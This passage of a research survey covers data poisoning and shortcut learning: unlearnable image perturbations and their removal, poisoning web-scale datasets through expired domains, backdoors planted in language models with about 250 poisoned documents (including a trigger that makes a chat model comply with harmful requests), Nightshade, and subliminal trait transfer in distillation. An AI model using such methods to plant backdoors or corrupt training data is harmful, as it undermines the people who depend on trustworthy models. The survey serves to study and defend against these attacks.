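*Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) tested random coloured patches at 8/255, arranged the same way for every picture in a class. Four large patches reduced the final accuracy to 11.45 percent, while a single tint over the whole picture left it at 74.79 percent. The tint's weaker effect fits the calculation, because pictures naturally differ in overall colour and brightness. Another, simpler reason is that the method could produce only eight tints for ten classes, so some classes had to share one.

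These patches only had to appear throughout a class and differ between classes to do damage, even though nobody optimised them for that purpose. The marks that cameras and scanners leave can meet the same two conditions.

A random split would not reveal the problem if the held-out pictures carried the same patterns, because a network that relied on those patterns would still appear highly accurate. Liu and colleagues took clean test pictures and added perturbations from randomly chosen training pictures, so that the pattern and the content usually indicated different classes. A network trained on the altered data gave the answer that matched the pattern 96.36 percent of the time. With robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to withstand adversarial training, the network's answer matched the pattern only 17.97 percent of the time, apparently because that noise works only with the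 picture for which it was made.

### Linear separability is neither necessary nor enough

The autoregressive patterns provide a counterexample to the idea that an effective perturbation must be linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues filled the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers and computed each further value from the eight others in a window of 3 by 3:

x_t = β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} + … + β₈x_{t−8}.

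Each class has its own coefficients β for each colour. The random start gives every picture a different pattern, so no fixed set of pixels is brighter in one class than in another. But a small filter containing the eight coefficients and a −1 computes

β₁x_{t−1} + … + β₈x_{t−8} − x_t = 0

wherever it is placed on a pattern from its own class. A convolutional network consists largely of such small filters, so it can recognise the class from the pattern with little effort.

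These patterns, with an average size of about 4.6 brightness steps, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.62 to 11.75 percent. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that a linear classifier fitted to the patterns reached only 39.58 percent, compared with 53.88 percent on clean pictures. Patterns therefore don't have to be linearly separable to reduce a model's accuracy.

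Perfectly separable perturbations don't always damage a model. Perturbations are perfectly separable if every picture of a class receives the same random noise and each class has different noise. In the autoregressive study, such noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 18.45 percent but left a VGG-19, another convolutional network, at 81.98 percent. At half the amplitude, it did no damage to the ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues similarly found that if their synthetic patterns were not enlarged into patches, accuracy stayed high when the training program cropped and flipped the pictures. This is probably because a fine pattern no longer lines up after such changes.

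A better account is that the pattern must be easy for the particular network to learn under its training program. Linear separability often makes a pattern easy to learn, and so can a match with the network's filters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured ease directly by counting the passes through the data before the training loss fell below 0.5. The fewer passes this took, the lower the network's peak accuracy over the course of training.

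Liu and colleagues propose that the perturbations make the network itself behave more like a linear classifier. As evidence, they trained networks on half-altered training sets and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which works best on nearly linear networks. At an attack size of 1/255, accuracy fell by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 points for networks trained on the clean half alone. Seven other kinds of perturbation also made networks more fragile. This evidence is indirect, because small changes would easily mislead a network that relies on faint patterns, whether or not it was nearly linear. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) studies the question using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

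Liu and colleagues made their perturbations using only a linear classifier. They made each picture's content less informative to that classifier and added a signal that it could easily link to the label. Making the perturbations took about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 15 hours for robust error-minimising noise. Training on the altered images reduced accuracy from 92.11 to 12.77 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00 to 2.26 percent on 100 classes of ImageNet.

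### What the networks learn anyway

If a network learned nothing but the shortcut, its internal features would be useless for clean pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) tested this by saving copies of networks throughout training on altered data. They froze every layer of each copy except the last, then retrained the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. As a baseline, they did the same with a network whose frozen layers had random weights.

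The baseline reached 35.97 percent. The network trained on class-targeted adversarial perturbations reached 69.99 percent after its last layer was replaced, up from 7.96 percent. The best result with autoregressive patterns was 58.73 percent. Error-minimising noise prevented useful learning more thoroughly, with networks reaching 39.56 percent when each picture had its own perturbation and 34.09 percent when each class shared one.

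With adversarial perturbations, the network's features improved throughout training, which makes sense if those perturbations contain real features of other classes. With autoregressive patterns or random noise, the network learned useful features during the first passes through the data, then lost them as it came to rely on the artificial pattern.

These results weaken the claim that such data are unlearnable, which matters to an owner who wants to keep information private. They do not give the trainer a good method, because the 5,000 clean pictures are a tenth of CIFAR-10, and Fowl and colleagues' network reached 82.30 percent accuracy when trained on a clean tenth alone.

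### Adversarial training, projection and compression

Adversarial training removes most of the damage because it trains the network to classify every picture within ε of an altered dog picture as a dog. The original picture is one of these, since the alteration changed it by at most ε. Adversarial training restored the accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' networks to 83.01 percent. In the 2023 study, it gave 84 to 87 percent for most kinds of perturbation, compared with 87.16 percent when the same procedure used clean pictures.

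The argument also explains why adversarial training fails against one attack, which changes a single pixel, the same one in every picture of a class, by an unlimited amount. The original picture is then far outside the limit, and adversarial training left accuracy at 11.77 percent.

Owners have tried to design perturbations that survive adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that adversarial training can still raise the loss on pictures with error-minimising noise, which gives the network something to learn. The paper's robust version of the noise minimises the loss that remains after adversarial training perturbs the pictures. But when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed the settings of adversarial training, accuracy on that data recovered to 87.07 percent.

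The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is harder to avoid. Fowl and colleagues cite a large network whose accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures falls from 76.13 to 47.91 percent with adversarial training, so a trainer might lose much of the benefit of using the altered data. Common changes to the pictures during training sacrifice less accuracy but barely help. When models were trained on altered data, blending pairs of pictures raised accuracy to only 15.86 percent, and smoothing them to only 11.94 percent.

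The 2023 study proposes a cheaper method for perturbations that a linear classifier can find:

1. Train a linear classifier on the altered pictures for a short time. Its weights W will contain the strongest linear shortcuts, one direction for each class.
2. Compute a set of perpendicular directions Q that span the same space as W.
3. Remove those directions from every picture, x′ = x − QQᵀx, and train the network on what remains.

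For CIFAR-10, this removes 10 of 3,072 dimensions. It raised accuracy from 14.49 to 89.98 percent for error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, and from 15.35 to 87.94 percent for the single-pixel attack. It did almost nothing against class-targeted adversarial perturbations, where accuracy rose from 7.96 to 14.74 percent, or against autoregressive patterns.

If every picture in a class shares a pattern, averaging the pictures can reveal it. In the simple model with independent pixels, averaging 5,000 pictures shrinks their variation from 0.25 to about 0.0035, while the shared pattern, at 8/255, stays at 0.031.

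Compression takes even less computation. In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson's *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested simple compression against 12 kinds of perturbation and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to an average of 81.73 percent. Later results from Liu, Chen and Zhang show how much the effect depends on the perturbation pattern. JPEG, a common image format, discards more fine detail at lower quality settings.

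| Training pictures | No compression | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 30 | JPEG, quality 10 | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45% | 90.99% | 87.67% | 83.90% | 88.84% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.82% | 25.75% | 70.94% | 80.94% | 89.15% |
| Class-targeted adversarial | 19.11% | 20.10% | 84.01% | 83.14% | 19.38% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 53.53% | 87.64% | 83.35% | 38.38% |
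| Synthetic patches | 23.92% | 26.17% | 40.20% | 79.34% | 82.79% |
| Made with a linear classifier | 12.87% | 35.26% | 58.37% | 76.71% | 17.01% |

Autoregressive patterns are fine-grained and weaken even under mild compression. The synthetic patches survive all but very heavy compression, but they depend on colour, so converting the pictures to greyscale removes most of their effect. Adversarial perturbations survive greyscale conversion but not moderate compression. A trainer who does not know which pattern was used would have to try several treatments and compare the results on clean pictures.

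Simply stopping training early can help the trainer. One network trained on adversarial perturbations reached 57.3 percent accuracy on clean pictures after eight passes through the data, but ended at 8.15 percent. The trainer would need clean held-out pictures to notice the peak, because accuracy on altered ones would keep rising.

The owner has to choose a perturbation once and cannot change copies that others have already downloaded. The trainer can wait for better remedies.

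### Pretrained networks and training without labels

Most of these experiments start from random weights, but many people start with a network already trained on other pictures. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, took such a network, froze some of its layers and trained the rest on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. With autoregressive patterns, freezing the first two of the network's four main blocks gave 79.27 percent accuracy, compared with 13.91 percent for training from scratch. With error-minimising noise, it gave 64.93 percent, compared with 18.47 percent from scratch. Training on clean pictures with the same blocks frozen gave 90.54 percent.

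The result depended heavily on which layers the trainer froze. With the last two blocks frozen instead, the network scored only 12.41 percent on autoregressive patterns. Wang and colleagues explain that pretrained early layers respond to the structure of natural objects and filter out much of the unnatural noise, but adapt to the noise if they can change during training. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also examines this weakness.

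Wang and colleagues found that perturbations designed for one set of pretrained weights transferred poorly to others. They propose perturbations that resemble natural features in the early layers, so that the frozen layers pass them on to later layers, and report that these remain effective under several forms of pretraining.

Training without labels is another obstacle for the owner. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to give similar representations to differently cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the same picture. Patterns that these changes destroy are of little use for this task, so the network tends to ignore them. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) found that most attacks designed for labelled training fail against self-supervised learning. One exception blurs each class with a slightly different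 filter. The blur affects the whole picture and survives cropping and recolouring, but even with this attack, accuracy stayed around 70 percent.

Their own method applies such a filter, then a second one that undoes most of the blur. The remaining distortion differs by class and serves as the shortcut. They report clearer pictures and more damage than with the original filters. A filter for each class also resembles an accidental artifact more closely than added noise does, because a lens blurs every picture taken through it similarly. However, when Liu, Chen and Zhang restricted the original filters to changes of at most 8/255, the customary limit, a network trained on the result still scored 87.45 percent, so this attack seems to need larger changes.

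## How contamination enters collections gathered from the web and from other models

Most laboratory attacks begin with the attacker's pictures already in the training set. An outsider would struggle to put them into CIFAR-10, which researchers download as a fixed collection. Large image-text models are more exposed, because they learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from websites that their trainers do not control.

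### Why a list of web addresses does not fix the pictures

Many very large image collections contain only the web addresses of pictures. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion addresses, each with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage maintainers from distributing copies. People who train on such a collection download the pictures from the listed addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list.

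*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the content at a web address can change after a dataset lists it. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can put any file at the old address. The dataset then pairs the new picture with the old caption. Expired domains accounted for 0.29 percent of the pictures in LAION-2B-en, a collection from 2022, and 6.48 percent of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010.

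An attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. New collections are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for less than $1,000.

To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and recorded the requests to them, without ever supplying an altered picture. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have contaminated.

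They also tested whether so few pictures could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent, and left the captions unchanged. The model trained on this copy assigned a chosen picture to the class they wanted 60 percent of the time, though this result comes from only ten classes. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90 percent of the time.

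Collections based on Wikipedia draw on its regular public snapshots, which preserve any false edit present when the copy is made, even though editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have contaminated 6.5 percent of the English articles in a snapshot. Blocked accounts and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that.

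The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method based on expired domains. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they found one such domain, where a domain dealer answered every request with an advertisement. They also checked a few thousand LAION-400M domains and found nothing malicious.

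Ordinary changes were far more common than malicious ones. Within about nine months of LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its pictures had changed measurably. Two teams that download the pictures on the same list at different times may therefore train on noticeably different data, even without an attacker. The dealer's advertisements, paired with the captions of the missing photographs, contaminated the data in the same way as the attack, but by accident.

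### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Six of the collections now include hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download program can check them. Three large collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

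Rejecting every downloaded picture whose hash differs from the original can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can use an adversarial perturbation to fool it.

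A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. Finding a mark that was already in the picture requires checking where the data came from and what they contain.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before releasing a snapshot so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that editors would undo 50 percent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day.

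### Is it the number of poisoned examples that counts, or their share?

A model such as CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text. Training pushes them to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and mismatched pairs different ones. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked such models with false captions. To make a model misread one chosen picture, they added copies of it with captions that described something else. Three such pairs among 3 million (0.0001 percent) succeeded 40 percent of the time. For a backdoor, they put a small patch on 300 different pictures (0.01 percent). This attack worked about half the time.

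These attacks poisoned only a small share of the data, but the patch was visible and the captions were wrong. Nobody reads millions of captions, so an attacker has less need to disguise poisoned examples than in a collection that people check.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger collections protect models by diluting the poison. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. As is customary, they trained the larger models on more tokens (words or parts of words).

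The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of about 22 with little change in the effect.

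The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
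|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Misread one chosen picture | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% success |
| Carlini and Terzis | Misread any picture with a patch | 300 | 0.01% | About 50% success |
| Carlini and colleagues | Misread one chosen picture | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish after a phrase | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest model | Worked at all four model sizes |

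Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

The closest parallel for images is in the 2021 study. With 300 poisoned pictures, the patch had about the same effect whether the collection contained 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, the effect stayed strong up to about a million pictures and then weakened, so there seems to be a minimum number of poisoned pictures that depends somewhat on the size of the collection.

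The evidence for attacks on a single picture is less clear. Three poisoned examples among 3 million succeeded 40 percent of the time, but 15 among 15 million succeeded only 20 percent of the time. The success rate fell even though the number of poisoned examples rose and their share stayed the same, which doesn't fit the idea that an attack needs either a fixed number or a fixed share. The two collections differed, and part of the gap may be due to chance because the success rates come from only 32 trained models.

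Diluting the data with clean pictures may do little against a backdoor because, as with the red square described earlier, those pictures don't contain the trigger and so can't counteract it. Dilution is far more effective against availability attacks, because every clean picture weakens them.

### Nightshade and the tools that remove it

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) turned poisoning into a tool for artists who do not want companies to train image generators on their work. An image generator produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Nightshade alters pictures so that a generator trained on them associates a word with the wrong thing. For example, a picture still looks like a dog to a person and is still captioned "dog", but the generator learns to draw a cat when prompted for a dog.

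The method resembles the feature collision attack on the fish and dog classifier. For a picture x of a dog and a generated picture a of a cat, it minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(d − p, 0),

where F is the generator's list of features for a picture and d estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person. The second term penalises any visible difference above the limit p. Nightshade therefore limits estimated visibility instead of the largest change to a pixel.

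In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, 100 altered pictures made it draw the wrong thing 85 percent of the time, and 200 raised this to 96 percent. It took 750 to 1,000 pictures with plainly false captions to reach similar rates. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the generator's output got worse even for prompts unrelated to those concepts.

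The word "dog" already has many correct examples in the training data, unlike an unusual trigger. In a generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned examples needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2 percent of that number. As with the availability attacks on single classes, the attack depends on the poisoned share of one concept's examples rather than of the whole collection. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, more than 92 percent of concepts each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04 percent of the pictures.

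About 0.1 percent of such captions mention dogs, which would be roughly 600,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic. If the 2 percent rule held at that scale, an attack on a common word like "dog" would take at least 12,000 altered pictures. The much lower figure of 100 applies to an existing generator that the researchers updated with 100,000 new pictures, only a few of which would have shown any one concept. Companies do update their generators this way, but the number of altered pictures an attack needs depends heavily on the size of the update.

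Artists took up the idea quickly. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, almost nine million times. The tools' availability also helps people who want to undo the protection, because they can run the tools on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on examples of this kind. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed suppresses the content of a picture, estimates the perturbation that remains and subtracts the estimate from the picture. It recognised 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that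 ordinary image-editing models can also remove such protections without special training.

Shan and colleagues point out that a company that detects and filters out Nightshade pictures has stopped training on them, as the artists wanted. Removing the perturbation is worse for the artists because it makes the pictures usable again. LightShed's high detection rate offers limited reassurance to people who inspect datasets, because the system learned from examples of known tools and may do much worse on a faint pattern of unknown origin.

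Shan and colleagues used Nightshade to attack generators they had trained or updated themselves, so their results do not show whether it has damaged any commercial generator.

### Poison Fountain and false web pages

In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to link to harmful training data so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data are computer code with errors and that the group openly wants to damage AI systems. A source told *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies. Landymore does not measure any damage, and leaves open how many websites would take part and whether companies could easily filter out the faulty code.

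The published successes of similar campaigns involve AI search summaries and chatbots repeating false stories. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that misinformation groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a false article about reporters and hot-dog-eating contests and found chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later.

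Despite the title of that post, a day is probably too short for the article to have entered a model's training data. The chatbots more likely found it through a web search while answering. If so, the models had not changed, and the false answer would disappear once the page left the search results. Contaminated training data would keep affecting a model after the page was gone.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

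Contamination can also enter through distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from output that has no visible connection to them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the best-known type of subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a language model that it loves owls and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They then train a second model on the numbers alone. The second model names owls when asked about animals and also mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

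The original explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, or nearly the same. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for the case where the two share a starting point and the teacher has taken one small training step from it. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its loss on the teacher's task falls or stays the same, to a first approximation.

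Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a derivation whose main idea fits in a few lines. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared starting weights. The teacher's step changes its weights by −ηₜ g, where ηₜ is the step size. Let J be the table that shows how the outputs to be imitated respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about −ηₜ Jg. A student that takes a step of size η to match them changes its own weights by about

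−η ηₜ Jᵀ J g.

Multiplying this by g gives the approximate change in the student's loss on the teacher's task:

−η ηₜ g · (Jᵀ J g) = −η ηₜ ‖Jg‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the loss cannot rise. The argument fails if the two models start from different random weights, because the difference between them is then mostly the difference between their starting points, which has nothing to do with the teacher's task. Even when the argument holds, it guarantees very little, because the improvement may be zero and real training takes thousands of steps instead of one.

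An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the effect can be large. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times:

1. They built a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning.
2. They trained the teacher to recognise MNIST digits, using only the ten digit outputs.
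3. They gave the student the teacher's original starting weights and trained it to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 pictures of random noise.
4. They tested the student on real digits, which it had never seen.

The students classified 55 percent of the digits correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. All 13 outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so learning to match the extra outputs moved those layers towards the teacher's, which also made the digit outputs useful.

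Kitkana and Arora then checked whether the theorem's explanation holds over many training steps. The direction that improved the imitation also improved digit recognition in 78 percent of the steps, though the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed this small shared part from every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. A weak but persistent overlap was enough to teach most students to read digits. Removing the overlap is hard in practice because it requires knowing which trait to block.

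Li and colleagues explain that random noise works better than real pictures in this experiment because it activates all parts of the network, whereas unrelated real pictures may affect few of the weights that matter for digits. They also found that transfer improves with the number of extra outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student's accuracy first rises as the teacher learns more, then falls once the teacher has moved too far from the shared starting point.

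Whether the same mechanism operates in language models is less certain. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a student language model learns a single constant shift in its internal activity, which pushes its answers towards owls, for example. This explanation failed for the digits, where a student that could adjust only the constants added in each layer stayed close to 10 percent accuracy. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes another proposal, in which the trait passes through the few places in a text where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. It also describes a dispute over whether the effect depends on the training algorithm. With plain gradient descent, one group found transfer and another found none.

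The effect also occurs with images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a teacher's hidden preference passed to a student through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers, and that the transfer was stronger when the student trained on more of the teacher's data. In the original type of experiment, transfer between different model families fell almost to zero. However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack that works across families, and none of the data filters tested reliably stopped it.

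The network that labels an image dataset and the network trained on it can share a starting point by accident. Suppose one team adapts a public network and uses it to label photographs, and another team trains the same public network on those labels. Even if all the labels look correct, the second network could pick up some of the first one's tendencies. This transfer would probably be weaker than in the digit experiment, because a single class name contains much less information than the exact outputs used there.

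## Camera and compression traces in large photograph collections

Models can also learn to use the faint traces that cameras and software leave in photographs as shortcuts. Unlike the synthetic patterns in "Training sets altered so that models learn nothing useful", these traces are not designed by an attacker. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding is coarser at lower quality settings. Many JPEG files also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling).

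Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found such a trace by accident. They trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph, hoping this would force it to recognise objects. For some photographs, the network instead used colour offsets left by the lens. Certain lenses shrink one colour, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the picture, so the offset between green and the other colours shows where a patch lay. The researchers then trained a network to predict each patch's position directly. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321, although the change was almost invisible.

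### Reading the settings from a network's features

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for similar traces in 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. Of the encoders, 24 were trained on pictures paired with text, as CLIP is, 11 on labelled pictures and 12 on unlabelled pictures. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to identify a photograph's settings from its features. If the features held no trace of a setting, the classifier could do no better than chance.

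To test settings that software controls, the researchers processed ImageNet photographs themselves and chose each training picture's setting at random, so that its content gave no clue to the setting. With the best image-text encoders, the classifier identified which of six JPEG settings had been used more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Its accuracy with these encoders also exceeded 80 percent for three degrees of sharpening and three of resizing. The mathematical method used for resizing was harder to identify. The classifier generally did worst with encoders trained without labels.

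The camera and its settings cannot be changed after a photograph is taken, so to study them the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their recorded settings. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. People photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier might infer a long lens from recognising a bird. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95 percent of every picture. If that refers to area, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels keeps only a frame about three pixels wide. With the pictures covered, the encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet classes.

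The frame was still enough to identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20 percent of the time with every image-text encoder, and more than 30 percent with some. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 percent of the time. Accuracy was higher on uncovered pictures, which suggests that content and camera are correlated. A narrow frame may still contain a little content, such as a strip of sky, so the masking reduces the influence of content but may not remove it.

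### When compression changes the answer

An encoder's features could contain these traces without affecting how it classifies objects. Ramos and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture according to the training pictures with the most similar features. For each test picture, they changed the compression of the training pictures so that either only those of the correct class or only those of the wrong classes had the same compression as the test picture.

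Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.80 to the nearest dog picture and 0.78 to the nearest cat picture, and matching compression adds 0.03. If the photograph's compression matches all the pictures or none of them, its nearest match is a dog, by a margin of 0.02. If the compression matches only the cat pictures, the nearest match is a cat, by 0.81 to 0.80.

Ramos and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment, with large differences between the two arrangements for some encoders, especially image-text ones. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. When all the training pictures had different settings from the test picture, or random ones, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when everything matched. An ordinary robustness test, which changes the compression of all the test pictures alike, would therefore miss most of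 the problem.

The type of camera had a similar effect. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. The search failed more often when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder, which otherwise almost always found the right picture, then found it less than 85 percent of the time. Photographs from the two types of camera may also differ visibly, for example in colour, so this is weaker evidence than the compression test that invisible traces have an effect.

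### Measuring the correlation between compression and class

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders pick up these traces. Much of the same team later proposed in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) that training rewards a network for using compression and camera settings because they correlate with what a picture shows. They report, for example, that photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

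They measured the correlation with Cramér's V. To calculate it, one makes a table with r rows for the classes and c columns for the compression settings, and compares the number of pictures in each cell, O, with the number expected if class and setting were unrelated, E. The expected number is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of pictures, n. Then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E and V = √( χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)) ).

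V is 0 if the two variables are unrelated and 1 if the correlation is as strong as possible. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, one camera took 90 percent of the cats and 10 percent of the dogs. Each cell would contain 2,500 pictures if camera and animal were unrelated, but the actual counts are 4,500 or 500, so χ² is 6,400 and V is 0.8.

Stojnić and colleagues found a weak correlation between JPEG settings and classes, with a Cramér's V of 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. V tends to be too high in tables with many classes. Even if settings and classes were unrelated, chance would produce a V of about √((r − 1)/n), where r is the number of classes and n is the number of images. That is roughly 0.028 for ImageNet-1k and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values are uncorrected, a standard correction would lower them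 to about 0.038 and 0.054, so ImageNet-21k would still have the higher value.

Networks trained on ImageNet-21k contained clearer traces than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet-1k, and the traces interfered more with classification. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because ImageNet-21k also has far more pictures and classes.

### Tying 22 compression settings to 1,000 classes

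To isolate the correlation, the researchers created it themselves:

1. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two types of chroma subsampling.
2. They assigned one setting at random to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so about 45 classes shared each setting.
3. They recompressed every training picture. With probability p it received its class's setting, and otherwise a random one.
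4. They trained a new network for each of several values of p, from 0 to 100 percent.

V is then approximately p. When p is 20 percent, about 24 percent of the pictures in a class have the setting assigned to that class, compared with 4.5 percent if settings were random.

As p rose, the JPEG setting became easier to detect from the network's features, and compression interfered more with classification. Resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture also became easier to detect, although the researchers had tied none of these to the classes. An ordinary network picks up such traces in its early layers and discards much of the information in its later ones, but the network trained with a strong correlation kept it throughout. Experiments with resizing instead of compression, and with vision transformers instead of a convolutional network, gave similar results.

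Accuracy on the original test pictures did not fall noticeably at weak correlations, but it fell increasingly at strong ones. When the researchers recompressed the test pictures by the same rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with p. Even at full strength, the compression setting only narrows 1,000 possible classes to about 45, but this helps when a picture's content is ambiguous. A test set split at random from such a collection would have shown only the rise in accuracy.

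At p = 0, the features contained less information about compression than those of a network trained on the original pictures. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign of the natural correlation in ImageNet. But recompressing the pictures at random also exposes the network to more varied compression within each class, which could make it less sensitive to compression. The comparisons between values of p are more convincing because all those networks were trained with the same 22 settings.

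### Camera settings and captions in LAION

About 40 million pictures in a newer version of LAION's web collection have recorded camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these pictures into 6,238 topics, which they used in place of classes, and selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample, where V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. For the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

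Camera type interfered most with the CLIP-style network trained on the most strongly correlated set, which was also the least accurate at recognising objects. The network trained on the most weakly correlated set was the most accurate and tended to suffer the least interference. There was no consistent relationship between the strength of the correlation and how clearly the features revealed the settings. The selection also changed which pictures each set contained, so the correlation may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

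### How much do weak natural correlations matter?

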